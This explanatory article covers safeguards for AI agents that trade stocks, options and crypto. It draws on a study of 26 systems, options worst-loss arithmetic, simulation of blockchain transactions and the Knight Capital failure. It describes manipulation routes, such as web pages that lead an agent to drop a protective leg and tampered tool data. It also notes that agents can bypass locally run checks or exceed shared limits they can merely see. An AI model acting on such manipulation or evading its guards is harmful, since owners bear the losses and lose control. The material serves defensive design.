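Robinhood limits an outside agent mainly by having it trade from a separate account. The agent can't change that restriction, but it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. If the owner of the example account moved $10,000 into an agent account, the agent couldn't trade with the remaining $90,000.

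Separating the accounts makes a mandate that covers all of the owner's money harder to enforce. Suppose the main account keeps its $12,000 of stock A and the agent puts all of its $10,000 into the same stock. The owner now has $22,000 of A, which exceeds the $20,000 limit even though neither account does on its own. A guard would have to add up the holdings in both accounts to detect this.

Human approval is applied less consistently. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that approvals are on by default, and Finder confirms this for the agents built into Robinhood's app. Finder reports that approvals for outside agents have not yet reached all customers. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to.

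Robinhood has since added options, but its documents are inconsistent about which options trades agents can place. Wang and Saxena report that a support article describes agents as only buying options, while the order tool's description also includes selling some options covered by cash or shares. Neither document allows uncovered options. To know the worst possible loss, a customer would need Robinhood to say which document is right.

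### tastytrade's confirmation token

An agent connected to tastytrade has to confirm each order before sending it. The process, described in tastytrade's *MCP Server*, has three steps:

1. The agent submits the order as a dry run, which checks it without placing it.
2. The dry run returns a token, a code that works once, expires after 60 seconds and is tied to the exact order through a hash.
3. The agent sends the real order with the token.

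If the agent tests an order for one share and then tries to buy a thousand, the token does not match and the order fails. But the same agent obtains and uses the token, so it can still confirm a wrong order if it tested that same order first. In its announcement, tastytrade tells customers that an order "requires a separate confirmation before it is sent", which a reader could easily take to mean confirmation by a person.

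A second check caps each order's effect on the account's buying power at $50,000 by default, so the $15,000 purchase of stock A would pass. The customer can lower the cap. Customers download the software that enforces it, run it on their own computers and supply it with their credentials, though tastytrade calls it a server and says that an agent cannot skip its safeguards. If the agent can read those credentials or change the software's settings, it can avoid both the token and the cap, leaving only the broker's remote checks.

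Other design choices are more cautious. A read-only setting removes every tool that can place or change an order. If the customer mistypes the name of the trading environment, the software connects to a test system, although it connects to the real market if the customer leaves the setting blank. Cancelling an order requires no token, so the confirmation step does not delay it.

A small change would make the confirmation binding. Wang and Saxena recommend sending it through a channel the agent does not control, tying it to the exact order, and showing the maximum loss calculated by the broker. If the confirmation token went to the customer's phone, the agent could not place the order until the customer passed it on.

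### The measurement of 26 systems

In their October 2026 preprint, Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems, including Robinhood's and tastytrade's interfaces. To find open-source candidates, they ran six searches on GitHub, which returned 765 projects. A keyword filter cut these to 468, and reading those left 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or can stop decisions about options. Most of the 215 are very new, with 129 appearing in the two weeks around a single hackathon, and 161 have no stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

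The two researchers could not examine all of these in depth, so they took a sample. They included all eight broker interfaces they found, both academic systems, and all seven eligible open-source projects with at least 20 stars. They then added nine less popular projects to cover designs missing from the other groups.

They graded each system on 18 safeguards, seven concerning honest errors and market moves and eleven concerning manipulation. A safeguard got full marks only if the documents showed that something outside the model enforces it. It got partial marks if it depended on the model following an instruction, if it was optional, or if the agent could clear it by itself. The table shows the results most relevant to where a guard sits.

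| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Limit outside the model | Maximum loss enforced | Can trade with no required human step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Open source, 20 stars or more | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Open source, fewer than 20 stars | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 17 |

According to the preprint, 10 systems enforce a limit outside the model, and in 7 others the agent can clear or disable the limit. The scoring rules for the group of 7 also cover limits that the operator can switch off. In schwab-mcp, for instance, a person approves each order through the chat service Discord unless the operator starts the program with a setting called "jesus-take-the-wheel". The remaining 5 systems that can place orders have no documented limit of this kind.

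The figure of 10 in 22 probably overstates how common such limits are. Six of the ten are among the less popular projects, which Wang and Saxena chose for variety and do not use to estimate how common a safeguard is. Among the brokers and better-known projects, only 4 of 15 systems have a limit outside the model. The definition also counts mandatory human approval as a limit. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation appear to qualify for that reason alone, which leaves only tastytrade and an open-source project called trading_skills with an automatic limit. tastytrade's limit is the $50,000 cap that runs on the customer's own computer.

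Only four systems, including the Alpaca and Robinhood interfaces, calculate the most an order could lose and refuse it if the loss is too large. A cap on order size can't replace this check, because a small options order can carry an unlimited loss. Wang and Saxena found that 13 of the 26 systems could reach such a loss, including six of the eight broker interfaces.

A project's popularity did not indicate how many safeguards it had. The two projects with the most safeguards had eight each, but one had no stars and the other had three. Of the two most popular open-source platforms, openalgo had two safeguards and lumibot had none in full. Lumibot got partial marks on 17 of the 18 safeguards, mostly for rules the model is supposed to follow or settings the operator may turn on. No broker interface had more than three safeguards.

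Scores based on documents miss undisclosed safeguards and count a safeguard as present even if a user has switched it off. For brokers, the first error probably matters more, because Rule 15c3-5 requires checks behind their agent interfaces that the interfaces' documentation need not mention. The scores reflect the most permissive settings the documents allow, so customers who choose stricter settings may be better protected than the scores indicate. One person did the original scoring, and language models helped score the 13 systems added later. No second person scored the systems independently, so borderline grades are uncertain. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

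### Who pays for a bad order

Where the guard sits matters to customers because they bear the losses if it fails. tastytrade makes them responsible for all orders from the account, including "automated or unattended trading", and for monitoring what the agent does. NinjaTrader's *Nina insights* says that customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place, and its *Safety & Disclosures* warns that losses on futures can exceed the initial deposit.

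Webull (2026) holds customers solely responsible for checking the details of an order before it executes. But Wang and Saxena found that its agent interface sends an options order without requiring a preview. The customer has no chance to check the order unless their AI app pauses for confirmation.

Finder reports similar terms at Public, SoFi and Coinbase. Coinbase's separate advisory service is registered as a fiduciary, so it must act in the client's interest, but it also leaves customers responsible for their own trading. Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked the agent to do with what it did, which may help in a dispute but does not guarantee a refund. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when a US broker fails and assets go missing, but it does not cover an agent's unwanted purchase at a solvent broker.

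Such terms determine whether the broker or the customer bears the loss, but they do not release the broker from Rule 15c3-5, which applies whether a person or a program wrote the order. Regulators have said less about the broker's other duties. In its 2026 report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) warned that a badly designed reward function, the measure of success an agent is set to pursue, could lead the agent to make decisions that harm investors. Finder reports that FINRA expects firms to have a framework for supervising such tools and applies the same rules to AI as to any other technology. Those rules were not written with customers' own agents in mind. FINRA's Rule 2360, for example, requires brokers to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading. Wang and Saxena point out that the broker assesses the customer's experience and finances, and so learns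 nothing about the software that will place the orders. They propose a separate, narrower approval for the agent.

In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. That statement covers the firm's own use of AI more clearly than it covers an agent the customer connects. In the US, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC in June 2026 who is accountable for an agent's decision, and whether a broker's obligations still apply when a third party's AI places the trade. Finder found no report of a public reply.

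## How can an order pass the check and still have a harmful effect?

Even a guard that controls the only route to the account may pass an order that loses far more than the owner would accept. The most common limits cap an order's size in shares, contracts or dollars. For stock bought with the account's own cash, such a cap also limits the loss, because $5,000 of stock cannot lose more than $5,000. For options, an order's size may have no relation to how much it can lose.

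### A spread with one leg missing

A *put option* gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the *strike*, on or before an expiry date. The seller receives a payment, the *premium*, but must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer chooses to sell, no matter how little the shares are worth by then. A *call option* gives its buyer the right to buy the shares at the strike, so its seller loses when the price rises.

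Wang and Saxena describe an order that combines two puts on the same stock with the same expiry. The agent sells a put with a $100 strike and buys one with a $95 strike. It receives $1 a share more for the first than it pays for the second, so the account takes in $100. Traders call this combination a *spread* and each option in it a *leg*.

| Share price at expiry | Sold $100 put | Bought $95 put | Total with both legs, including the $100 | Total without the bought put |
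|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $0 | $0 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $95 | −$500 | $0 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $50 | −$5,000 | +$4,500 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$10,000 | +$9,500 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

With both legs, the account can lose at most $400, because below $95 the bought put gains as much as the sold put loses. Without the bought put, it can lose up to $9,900, assuming it still takes in only $100. If the agent never bought the $95 put, the maximum loss would be somewhat smaller because the account would save the put's cost.

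With either order, the agent has sold one contract and is betting that the share price will hold up. A guard that counts the contracts sold or checks the direction of the bet would treat the two orders alike. Of the 13 systems in Wang and Saxena's sample that can reach an unlimited loss, four enforce a cap on order size.

An attacker can make an agent drop the protective leg with a web page that truthfully describes the bought put as a cost that rarely pays off. Checking the page's facts would reveal nothing wrong, and a person who approves orders would see a routine trade that brings in money. The trade's record also looks good for a long time, because a seller of unprotected options profits in most months and occasionally loses a great deal. Wang and Saxena recall a human-run fund that sold uncovered options on natural gas. In 2018, after the gas price jumped 18%, the fund told about 290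 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe more.

### Calculating the worst loss

To tell the two orders apart, the guard has to add up the legs. If p is the share price at expiry, the result for the account is

V(p) = C + Σ nᵢ · fᵢ(p)

C is the premiums received minus the premiums paid, fᵢ(p) is what one contract of leg i pays its buyer at price p, and nᵢ is the number of contracts, negative for those the agent sold. The worst loss is the negative of the lowest value of V across all prices from zero upwards.

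The guard doesn't need to try every price, because each leg's payoff is a straight line that bends only at its strike. The total is therefore lowest at one of the strikes, at a price of zero, or somewhere above the highest strike. Alpaca's *Options Level 3 Trading* describes a similar calculation, which the broker uses to set the collateral a customer must keep. It quotes a margin rule that tests only the strikes, which is enough for the spreads the rule covers, but a guard may receive any order. If the guard tested the $100 put alone only at its strike, it would find no loss and miss the $9,900 loss at a price of zero.

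Above the highest strike, the guard needs the slope of the line:

slope = shares held + 100 × (calls bought − calls sold)

If the slope is negative, the account loses money with every dollar the share price rises. A share price has no upper limit, so an uncovered call has no maximum loss for the guard to compare with a cap.

Suppose the example account's mandate allowed options. Its $12,000 of stock A is 240 shares at $50, and each call covers 100 shares. If the agent sells two calls on A, the shares cover them, and the account still gains $40 for every dollar that A rises above the strike (240 − 200 = 40). If it sells three, the account loses $60 for every dollar that A rises above the strike (240 − 300 = −60), without limit. The guard could downsize that order to two calls.

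A guard that ignored the account's holdings would get both orders wrong, because any sold call looks uncovered on its own. Alpaca has a version of this problem because it accepts a combined options order only if the legs cover one another within that order, which can stop a customer from replacing one sold call with a later one in a single step.

Holdings also matter when the agent closes a position. If the account already holds the $400 spread, selling the $95 put only closes a position it owns, but raises the worst possible loss to about $9,900. A blanket exemption for closing orders would allow this sale, so the guard must compare the worst possible loss before and after the order.

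Assessing positions together can also prevent the check from wrongly blocking orders. In one of Alpaca's examples, a customer has two call spreads on the same share. They require $1,000 of collateral when assessed separately but none when assessed together, because at every price where one spread loses, the other gains at least as much.

Few systems enforce a maximum loss, but an owner may get part of that protection from the broker. According to Interactive Brokers' *Options Levels 1-4*, a customer with Level 3 permission can use only strategies with a limited maximum loss, which rules out uncovered calls. But a limited loss can still be large, and the loss on a sold put is technically limited too, so the owner still needs a cap in dollars.

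The calculation assumes that the legs expire together and that the account closes everything at expiry. If the bought put expires a month before the sold one, the account is unprotected for that month. Interactive Brokers' Level 2 therefore requires the bought option in a spread to last at least as long as the sold one.

The spread can also lose more than $400 even if both legs expire on the same Friday. Suppose the share closes at $97. The holder of the $100 put exercises it, so the account has to buy 100 shares for $10,000. The $95 put expires worthless, which leaves the shares unprotected. If they open at $80 on Monday, the account has lost $1,900, net of the $100 it received. Alpaca's *What risks should you consider before using level 3 options trading* warns that customers can end up with unintended stock positions this way, especially near expiry. None of the 26 systems that Wang and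 Saxena scored fully enforces rules for such cases. A guard could require the agent to close spreads the day before they expire, but the buyer of a put on a US share can exercise it before then.

### Figures the guard should work out itself

The worst-loss calculation uses only the terms of the order and the account's holdings. Other checks need market prices and estimates of risk. If the agent supplies these, any mistakes in them carry over into the guard's checks.

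One such estimate is an option's *delta*, which is how much the option's price changes when the share price changes by $1. Suppose the agent proposes buying 10 calls on stock A, which cover 1,000 shares, and reports a delta of 0.1. The calls would then behave like 100 shares, or $5,000 of stock, and raise the account's exposure to A from $12,000 to $17,000. If the true delta is 0.5, they behave like 500 shares, or $25,000, and exposure rises to $37,000. With a $20,000 exposure limit, the check would pass the order using the reported delta but stop it using the true one, even though its arithmetic is correct both times.

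The agent may have copied the wrong delta from a tool without detecting the error. Wang and Saxena point out that trading agents usually receive such figures from a tool, so an attacker who alters the tool's output also alters the order. They cite an earlier simulation, *TradeTrap*, in which false reports about its account turned a stock-trading agent's 0.9% gain into a 61% loss. A measure of how much of its capital the agent was using rose from 21% to 647%.

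To prevent this, the guard can get prices, like holdings, from its own connection to the broker or exchange, and calculate the risk figures itself. For an option, it can use a standard pricing model, which takes the share price, the strike, the time to expiry, an interest rate and the expected size of price movements. The guard has every input except the last, so it searches for the value that makes the model's price match the market price, called the option's *implied volatility*. It can then calculate delta from the same model and reject the agent's figure if it differs too much from the calculated one. Only three of the 26 systems work out these figures from a pricing model or an authoritative source and check them.

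Recalculation is only as reliable as the quotes it uses. If buyers offer $1 for an option and sellers ask $2, a wide range of volatilities fits those quotes, and the guard should use the one that gives the highest risk. In a thinly traded option, even a small order can move the quotes. Some figures also depend on price history, such as how today's implied volatility ranks against the past year's, so the guard would need its own records to check them.

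An independent source may also be out of date. CME Group's *User Help System* describes a risk tool for futures and options that determines deltas at the start of each trading session. A morning delta of 0.3 could be far too low by the afternoon if the price has jumped. The guard should recalculate such figures after a large move.

### Prices that move before the fill

Even if the guard's figures are accurate when it checks an order, the price can change before the order fills. Suppose an account may hold at most $20,000 of stock A, and the agent proposes to buy 150 shares at the market price, which is $50. The purchase would cost $7,500 and raise the holding from 240 shares to 390, worth $19,500, so the guard allows it. Before the order fills, good news raises the price to $55. The purchase then costs $8,250, and the holding is worth $21,450, which is over the limit.

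Computer security researchers call this kind of flaw *time-of-check to time-of-use*. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested AI agents for it on 66 tasks in which an agent checks something, such as a file, and acts on it later. They tried rewriting the prompts, monitoring for changes and combining tools so that less could happen between the two steps. These measures shortened the vulnerable period by up to 95%, but the share of runs with the flaw fell only from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The tasks did not involve trading, where prices move even without an attacker.

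Agents that operate a website have the same problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies pages that change after an agent has chosen where to click but before the click registers. On a broker's website, such a change could make the agent click a different button from the one it chose.

The simplest protection for a purchase is a price limit. The guard can calculate the highest safe limit by dividing $20,000 by the 390 shares the account would own, which gives $51.28. With a limit of $51, the holding is worth at most $19,890 when the order fills. If the share price is $55, the order stays open without filling.

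A price limit protects against a move in only one direction. If the agent's order to buy company A's shares at no more than $50 is still waiting when the company admits to fraud, other investors will sell to it, and the shares may be worth $40 an hour later. A price limit on a sale can leave the account holding shares as they fall, because an order to sell at no less than $50 will not fill if the price drops straight to $45 and stays there.

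An expiry time limits how long an order can wait to be filled. Many orders last until the end of the trading day, but an agent that reacts to news may need only a minute. The guard can set a short expiry on purchases and a longer one on orders that close a risky position. The order's expiry is separate from the expiry of the guard's approval, which limits how long the executor may wait before sending the order. With a short expiry, fewer orders fill after the market has changed, but some legitimate orders will lapse, and a price can still move a long way in a minute.

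The third protection is to check again just before the order is sent. The executor fetches the current price and holdings, and the guard repeats its calculation. This catches changes in the account that a price limit would miss. Suppose the guard has approved the sale of two calls on A because the account's 240 shares cover them. Before the order is sent, the owner sells 150 shares by hand. The remaining 90 do not cover even one call, so the same order could now lose an unlimited amount. The second check has to be fast, which favours code over a language model.

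Some delay between the check and the fill always remains, because the order still has to reach the exchange and find a counterparty. Checks at the exchange happen closest to the fill. Cboe, which runs US options exchanges, includes minimum and maximum price checks among its risk controls for multi-leg orders (Cboe, 2026). These checks can stop an order with an absurd price, but the exchange does not know the owner's mandate.

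A spread carries a further risk during the delay, because the sold put may fill while the bought one does not. Alpaca's combined orders prevent this, since all the legs fill together or none do. Wang and Saxena leave open how to protect customers of brokers that send the legs separately. One option is to buy the protective put first and sell the other only after the first has filled. If the second order fails, the account can lose at most the price of the protective put, but it may have missed a worthwhile price for the spread.

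Wang and Saxena also recommend that brokers calculate the worst loss of each leg alone and reject the order if any leg's loss exceeds the cap. A broker that applied this rule to every order would reject the $400 spread under a $5,000 cap, because the sold put alone could lose $9,900. It makes more sense to apply the rule only to orders whose legs can fill separately.

### What the code on a blockchain will do

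Unlike an order to a stockbroker, which has a few fields with fixed meanings, a blockchain transaction can run any program, and the person or guard that approves it may see only a description. In February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by getting its staff to approve a transaction that looked routine on their screens but handed over control of a wallet.

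A guard can find out what a transaction does by *simulating* it, which means running it on a copy of the blockchain's current state without publishing it. The guard records the account's balances before and after and compares the change with the request. For the swap of 1,500 USDC for at least 0.50 WETH, the simulation should show that the account has 1,500 less USDC and at least 0.50 more WETH, has paid a fee and has lost nothing else. *ChainClaw* (2026), a design for agents that use blockchains, requires simulation. If the result is unsafe, the agent has to plan again, and the user sees a plain-language preview of the transaction before signing.

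Some fraudulent tokens let people buy but not sell. The purchase goes through as described, so the guard should also simulate a later sale. *Why Trick Me* (2023) detects these tokens by simulating a sale and recording the buyer's balance before and after it. The test covers only the program's current state, and the program's owner may be able to block sales later.

Comparing balances misses transactions that take nothing immediately. On many blockchains, an owner can give a program permission to spend one of their tokens. The balances stay the same when the owner signs, but the program can empty the account the next day. A transaction can also change who controls a wallet without moving any money. The guard therefore has to compare permissions and control as well as balances. *WalletProbe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) found that 29 of 39 popular browser wallets and security add-ons failed to warn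 about some kinds of spending permission. Twenty of them treated two forms of unlimited permission with the same effect differently.

When a transaction has many effects, the guard also has to decide which of them the description covers. *Mind the Gap*, a different paper by Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), studies organisations whose members vote on proposals that a blockchain then carries out as code. Most voters read a proposal's description but not its code. The paper's system simulates each proposal from submission through the vote to execution and lists what the code does. A language model then looks for a passage in the description that supports each action, and any action without one counts as a mismatch.

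This worked better than asking the model whether the description and the code matched overall, which missed many mismatches. In cross-validation, the system caught 98.3% of the mismatches, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct. It could simulate 89.3% of executed proposals, leaving the rest unchecked. Among more than 10,000 executed proposals, the researchers identified 69 that appeared clearly malicious, nine of which the projects had confirmed. They also tested the system with descriptions written to fool it, and it withstood about 80% of the attempts by an attacker with partial knowledge of how it worked.

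A trading guard could apply the same test by comparing an agent's description of a trade with the trade's simulated effects. If the agent describes only a swap but the simulation also shows a spending permission, the description doesn't account for the permission. Code can do most of this comparison because a single trade has few effects, and they consist mainly of names and amounts.

### When the simulation is wrong

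A transaction can behave differently from its simulation because other transactions may run first. Suppose the simulation shows that a swap will bring in 0.52 WETH. If another trader notices the pending swap and buys WETH first, the price rises and the account gets less. Hu and colleagues found that all ten wallets and add-ons with a simulator were vulnerable to this problem, which they consider an inherent limit of simulation.

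A hostile program may also detect that it is running in a simulation. Hu and colleagues found that two wallets, MetaMask and Rabby, simulated transactions with a fee price of zero, which a real transaction would not normally have. A program could check for that value, show the user a generous payout in the simulation, and take the user's money on the real blockchain. They found 26 programs that depended on such values and could move funds as a result. After their report, both wallets stopped showing simulated results for such transactions, which is safer but leaves the user without a preview.

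A program written in good faith can also vary in its effect. Cai and colleagues give the example of a transfer whose amount depends on the market price when it is executed. In the organisations they study, the vote takes place after the proposal and before execution, so the price may be quite different by the time the transfer is executed.

Two designs deal with part of this uncertainty. *TxT* (2023) labels a transaction by whether it is certain to follow the same path on the real blockchain. The user must then check that no other transaction has changed the relevant state since. *OMNIINTENT* (2026) predicts the next block from the transactions already waiting, simulates the user's transaction in several possible orders, and warns the user unless it succeeds in most of them. But neither method can account for transactions not yet submitted, and a transaction that succeeds can still get a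 bad price.

The surest protection against a bad price is to put the limit in the transaction itself. The swap can require at least 0.50 WETH before a deadline. The blockchain checks this condition as it carries out the trade, with no delay between the two. If the swap would bring in only 0.49 WETH, it fails and the account loses only the fee. The guard still has to check that the transaction contains the right limit. The faulty swap that Arbiter is meant to catch does not. The limit also covers only the amount received, so it would not stop a spending permission elsewhere in the transaction.

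### Permitted trades that are bad trades

A guard can identify some poor trades before they are placed. If buyers offer $1.00 a share for an option and sellers ask $1.50, buying a contract costs $150, and selling it back immediately would return only $100. Wang and Saxena recommend rejecting market orders where this gap is wide. The guard can also check whether an option expires before the event it was bought for, as when an agent buys a call expiring on 15 March because of an announcement on 20 March.

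Harm is harder to detect when an attacker exploits an agent's predictability. Wang and Saxena describe an attacker who studies an agent's past orders in a thinly traded option, publishes news that will trigger another one, and takes the other side at a favourable price. Each of the agent's orders is small and ordinary, so it passes a size cap. Refusing options with little trading would give attackers fewer opportunities, but it would also block some legitimate trades, and nobody has yet measured that loss.

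In other cases, the order is sound in every respect the guard can check, but its result depends on what happens after it is placed. Suppose the agent expects good results from a company and buys a 30-day call with a strike at the current share price. Because investors are waiting for the results, the option is expensive, with an implied volatility of 80%. The results are good and the shares rise 5%, but implied volatility falls to 25% because the uncertainty is gone. Wang and Saxena calculate that the call loses money unless the shares rise more than 8.7%, so the agent loses money even though it was right about the results.

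Before that trade, the guard could verify the price, the implied volatility and the most the account could lose, which is the premium. It could also calculate the 8.7%, given an assumption about how far volatility would fall. It could not calculate how much the shares would rise. The guard would need its own forecast of that rise to refuse the trade because of it, which would make the guard a second trading agent. It would then block good trades whenever its forecast was worse than the first agent's.

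## How can orders that each pass add up to too much risk?

If a guard's only limit is $5,000 per order, it will refuse a single $50,000 order for stock A but allow an agent to buy the same amount in ten orders of $5,000. The agent might do this without trying to evade the limit. For example, it could read ten favourable articles about company A and buy a modest amount after each one. *TradeGauntlet* compares per-order limits with limits on the total in its simulated market.

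The example account's $20,000 limit applies to its holding of a stock, which changes only when an order fills. The limit would stop the agent if each order filled before the next one arrived, but it fails when orders overlap. If all ten orders arrive within a second, before any has filled, the guard calculates each time that another $5,000 would raise the holding from $12,000 to $17,000, and allows the order. If all ten then fill, the account holds $62,000 of A.

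### Reserving room for approved orders

To prevent this, the guard has to count the orders it has approved as well as the shares the account already owns:

room = limit − holding − approved purchases that have not yet filled

When the guard approves a purchase, it immediately subtracts the amount from the room. This is a *reservation*. With reservations, the first of the ten orders reduces the room from $8,000 to $3,000, and the guard cuts the second to $3,000 and denies the rest. *Pollard* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in general, also requires that the amount already used, the amounts reserved and the new request together fit within the limit.

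Exchanges offer brokers limits on similar totals. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has optional credit limits on executed orders, on open orders, and on the two combined. For the ten purchases, only the combined limit would count both the $12,000 already in the account and the orders still waiting to fill.

The guard should not subtract an open sell order from the holding until the order fills. If the agent has offered $5,000 of A at a price nobody will pay, the account still owns those shares, and a guard that had already subtracted them could let the holding reach $25,000.

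### Two agents and $8,000 of room

Suppose two agents trade for the example account. One trades on company results and the other on price trends. Each proposes to buy $6,000 of A at the same moment.

| Event | Without reservation | With reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Guard checks the first order | Allows $6,000, room still shows $8,000 | Allows $6,000, room falls to $2,000 |
| Guard checks the second order | Allows $6,000 | Downsizes to $2,000, room falls to zero |
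| Both orders fill | Holding is $24,000 | Holding is $20,000 |

The guard has to check how much room is left and reserve it in a single step that no other order can interrupt. If it processes the two orders in parallel, it may read $8,000 of room for both before recording either reservation, and both orders pass as before. An agent might use a preliminary check to plan a trade, but that check doesn't guarantee that the room will still be there when the agent places the order. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running AI agents, the preliminary check can reject a request that is too large, but it reserves nothing for one that fits.

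Showing both agents the current total may not keep them within a shared limit. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested teams of three AI agents that shared a limit of 20 commands on a software task. Without help, the teams ran 57 to 72 commands. When they could see a live count, the median fell to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. When software refused the 21st command, all five teams stopped at 20 and made about as much progress on the task as before. The experiment used one model and five runs per condition, and Heng works for an AI company, so the exact figures may not carry over to trading. But the teams that saw the count could exceed the limit because nothing stopped an agent from ignoring it, and that probably applies to trading too.

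An earlier version of the same experiment failed because the guard tracked an internal tally instead of the commands the teams actually ran, which numbered 22 to 67. A trading guard would have the same flaw if it counted orders or contracts to enforce a limit in dollars.

Another solution is to divide the room under the limit among the agents in advance. Heng gave one agent 14 commands and another 6, and no team went over its limit. In the example account, each trading agent could have $4,000, so the guard would cut each purchase to that amount. This needs no shared record, but it wastes room. If the second agent bought no A, the first could still buy only $4,000. A shared record lets the agents use all the room but favours whichever order arrives first.

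### When to release a reservation

The guard has to adjust the reservation as the order fills. The first proposal in the example account is to buy 100 shares at no more than $50 each, so the guard reserves $5,000. When 60 shares fill, $3,000 moves from the reservation to the holding, and the other $2,000 stays reserved until the remaining 40 shares fill or the order lapses. If the guard updated the holding but kept the whole reservation, it would count $3,000 twice and might refuse legitimate orders. A market order has no maximum price, so the guard needs to reserve somewhat more than the shares would cost at the current price.

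An order can fill while the request to cancel it is on its way to the exchange. The guard should therefore release the room held for the order only once the broker has confirmed the cancellation and reported how many shares filled.

The hardest case is when the connection drops after the executor sends an order, and nobody knows whether the broker received it. In *Pollard*, reservations expire so that a crashed program cannot hold room forever, but the guard may then give the room to a second order before the first one is known to have filled. *Pollard* therefore guarantees its limit only if each action's reservation lasts until the action is settled. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation if it is certain that the action never started, and charges the full amount if the outcome remains unclear. That is a better default for a trading account, where the guard can also query the broker for open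 orders. Each order should carry its own identifier, so that retrying after a dropped connection does not buy the shares twice.

The record should include recent losses too, because a limit on holdings does not restrict how often an agent trades. If the agent buys $8,000 of A and sells it again, it frees the room it used under the limit but loses the difference between the buying and selling prices. At $40 a round trip, 75 round trips in a day would cost $3,000 without the holding exceeding $20,000. The guard needs to add these losses to any fall in the value of open positions.

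The guard can also reserve room for losses that have not happened yet. Suppose the account is down $2,500 today and two agents each propose an options spread that can lose at most $400. Either spread alone could bring the day's loss to $2,900, but together they could bring it to $3,300, which exceeds the example mandate's $3,000 limit. A guard that reserves $400 for the first spread will deny the second. This is stricter than the mandate, which stops new positions only after the account has lost $3,000.

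### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its software, which was not AI, kept filling orders that were already complete. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received *parent orders* and filled them by sending smaller *child orders* to exchanges. Its code still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

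In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, 212 parent orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. It sent child orders continuously because it could no longer count what had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.

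In about 45 minutes, the router obtained over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion of unwanted short positions in 74 others. The average execution was for only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each child order would probably have done little. The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls on the total:

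- No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- Some trading groups had position limits, but these ignored outstanding orders.
- Knight had no limit on the whole firm's exposure that automatically blocked new orders.
- An internal account, the 33 Account, collected trades that Knight's systems could not match to a parent order. It had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it by stopping orders.
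- The main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

At a steady rate, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second. If they had all gone into the 33 Account, an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect in about a second. Instead, staff saw the positions growing and tried to fix the router while it was still trading. One attempted fix was to remove the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5.

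Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the error arose after those checks. An AI agent's guard has the same weakness if another program splits or resends its approved orders. The executor can prevent this by linking every child order to its parent's reservation. If the guard has approved 100 shares and 100 have filled, the reservation is used up and the executor sends nothing more. This would also stop an executor from resending an order because it missed the report of a fill. It would not stop an agent from submitting a new proposal for the same reason, so the guard still needs limits on the whole account.

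### Several bets on one event

*Beyond Forecasting*, a July 2026 workshop paper, describes a prediction-market agent with five limits: a cap per trade, a cap per event, a total cap, a stop-loss on each position, and a halt on new positions after a drawdown. Code outside the model enforces all five, but the paper does not give the thresholds.

The cap per event is needed because contracts that look separate can all lose together. On 20 March 2026 the agent found contracts on whether the price of crude oil would reach $100, $105, $110 or $120 by the end of the month. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if oil reaches the stated price, and a "No" contract pays $1 if it does not. Imagine that the agent stakes $1,000 on "No" at each of the first three prices:

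| Highest official oil price that month | Losing contracts | Stakes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | None | $0 |
| $100 to $104.99 | $100 | $1,000 |
| $105 to $109.99 | $100 and $105 | $2,000 |
| $110 or more | All three | $3,000 |

A cap of $1,000 per trade allows all three bets, although a jump in the oil price could wipe them all out. With a cap of $1,500 per event, the guard would allow the first bet, cut the second to $500 and deny the third.

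In practice, the agent recommended only the $100 contract and passed over the $105 and $110 ones, partly because they were so closely related to it. "No" cost 34.6 cents, and the agent put the chance that it would pay at 82%. Its formula for sizing bets gave a stake of 18.1% of the account. Three stakes of that size would have put more than half the account on the oil price.

Adding up stakes can also overstate the risk. If the agent buys "Yes" on oil reaching $100 and "No" on oil reaching $110, at least one contract will pay out, so the agent can't lose both stakes. Both pay out if oil's highest price falls between $100 and $110. As with an options spread, the guard can calculate the total loss for each possible outcome and compare the largest loss with the limit.

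For this calculation, the guard has to group positions that share a risk. That is easy for four contracts on the same oil price, but harder for an oil contract and shares in an airline that buys a lot of fuel. The example account has the same problem with stock A, calls on A, and a fund that holds A. A limit on the shares alone would miss the calls and the fund.

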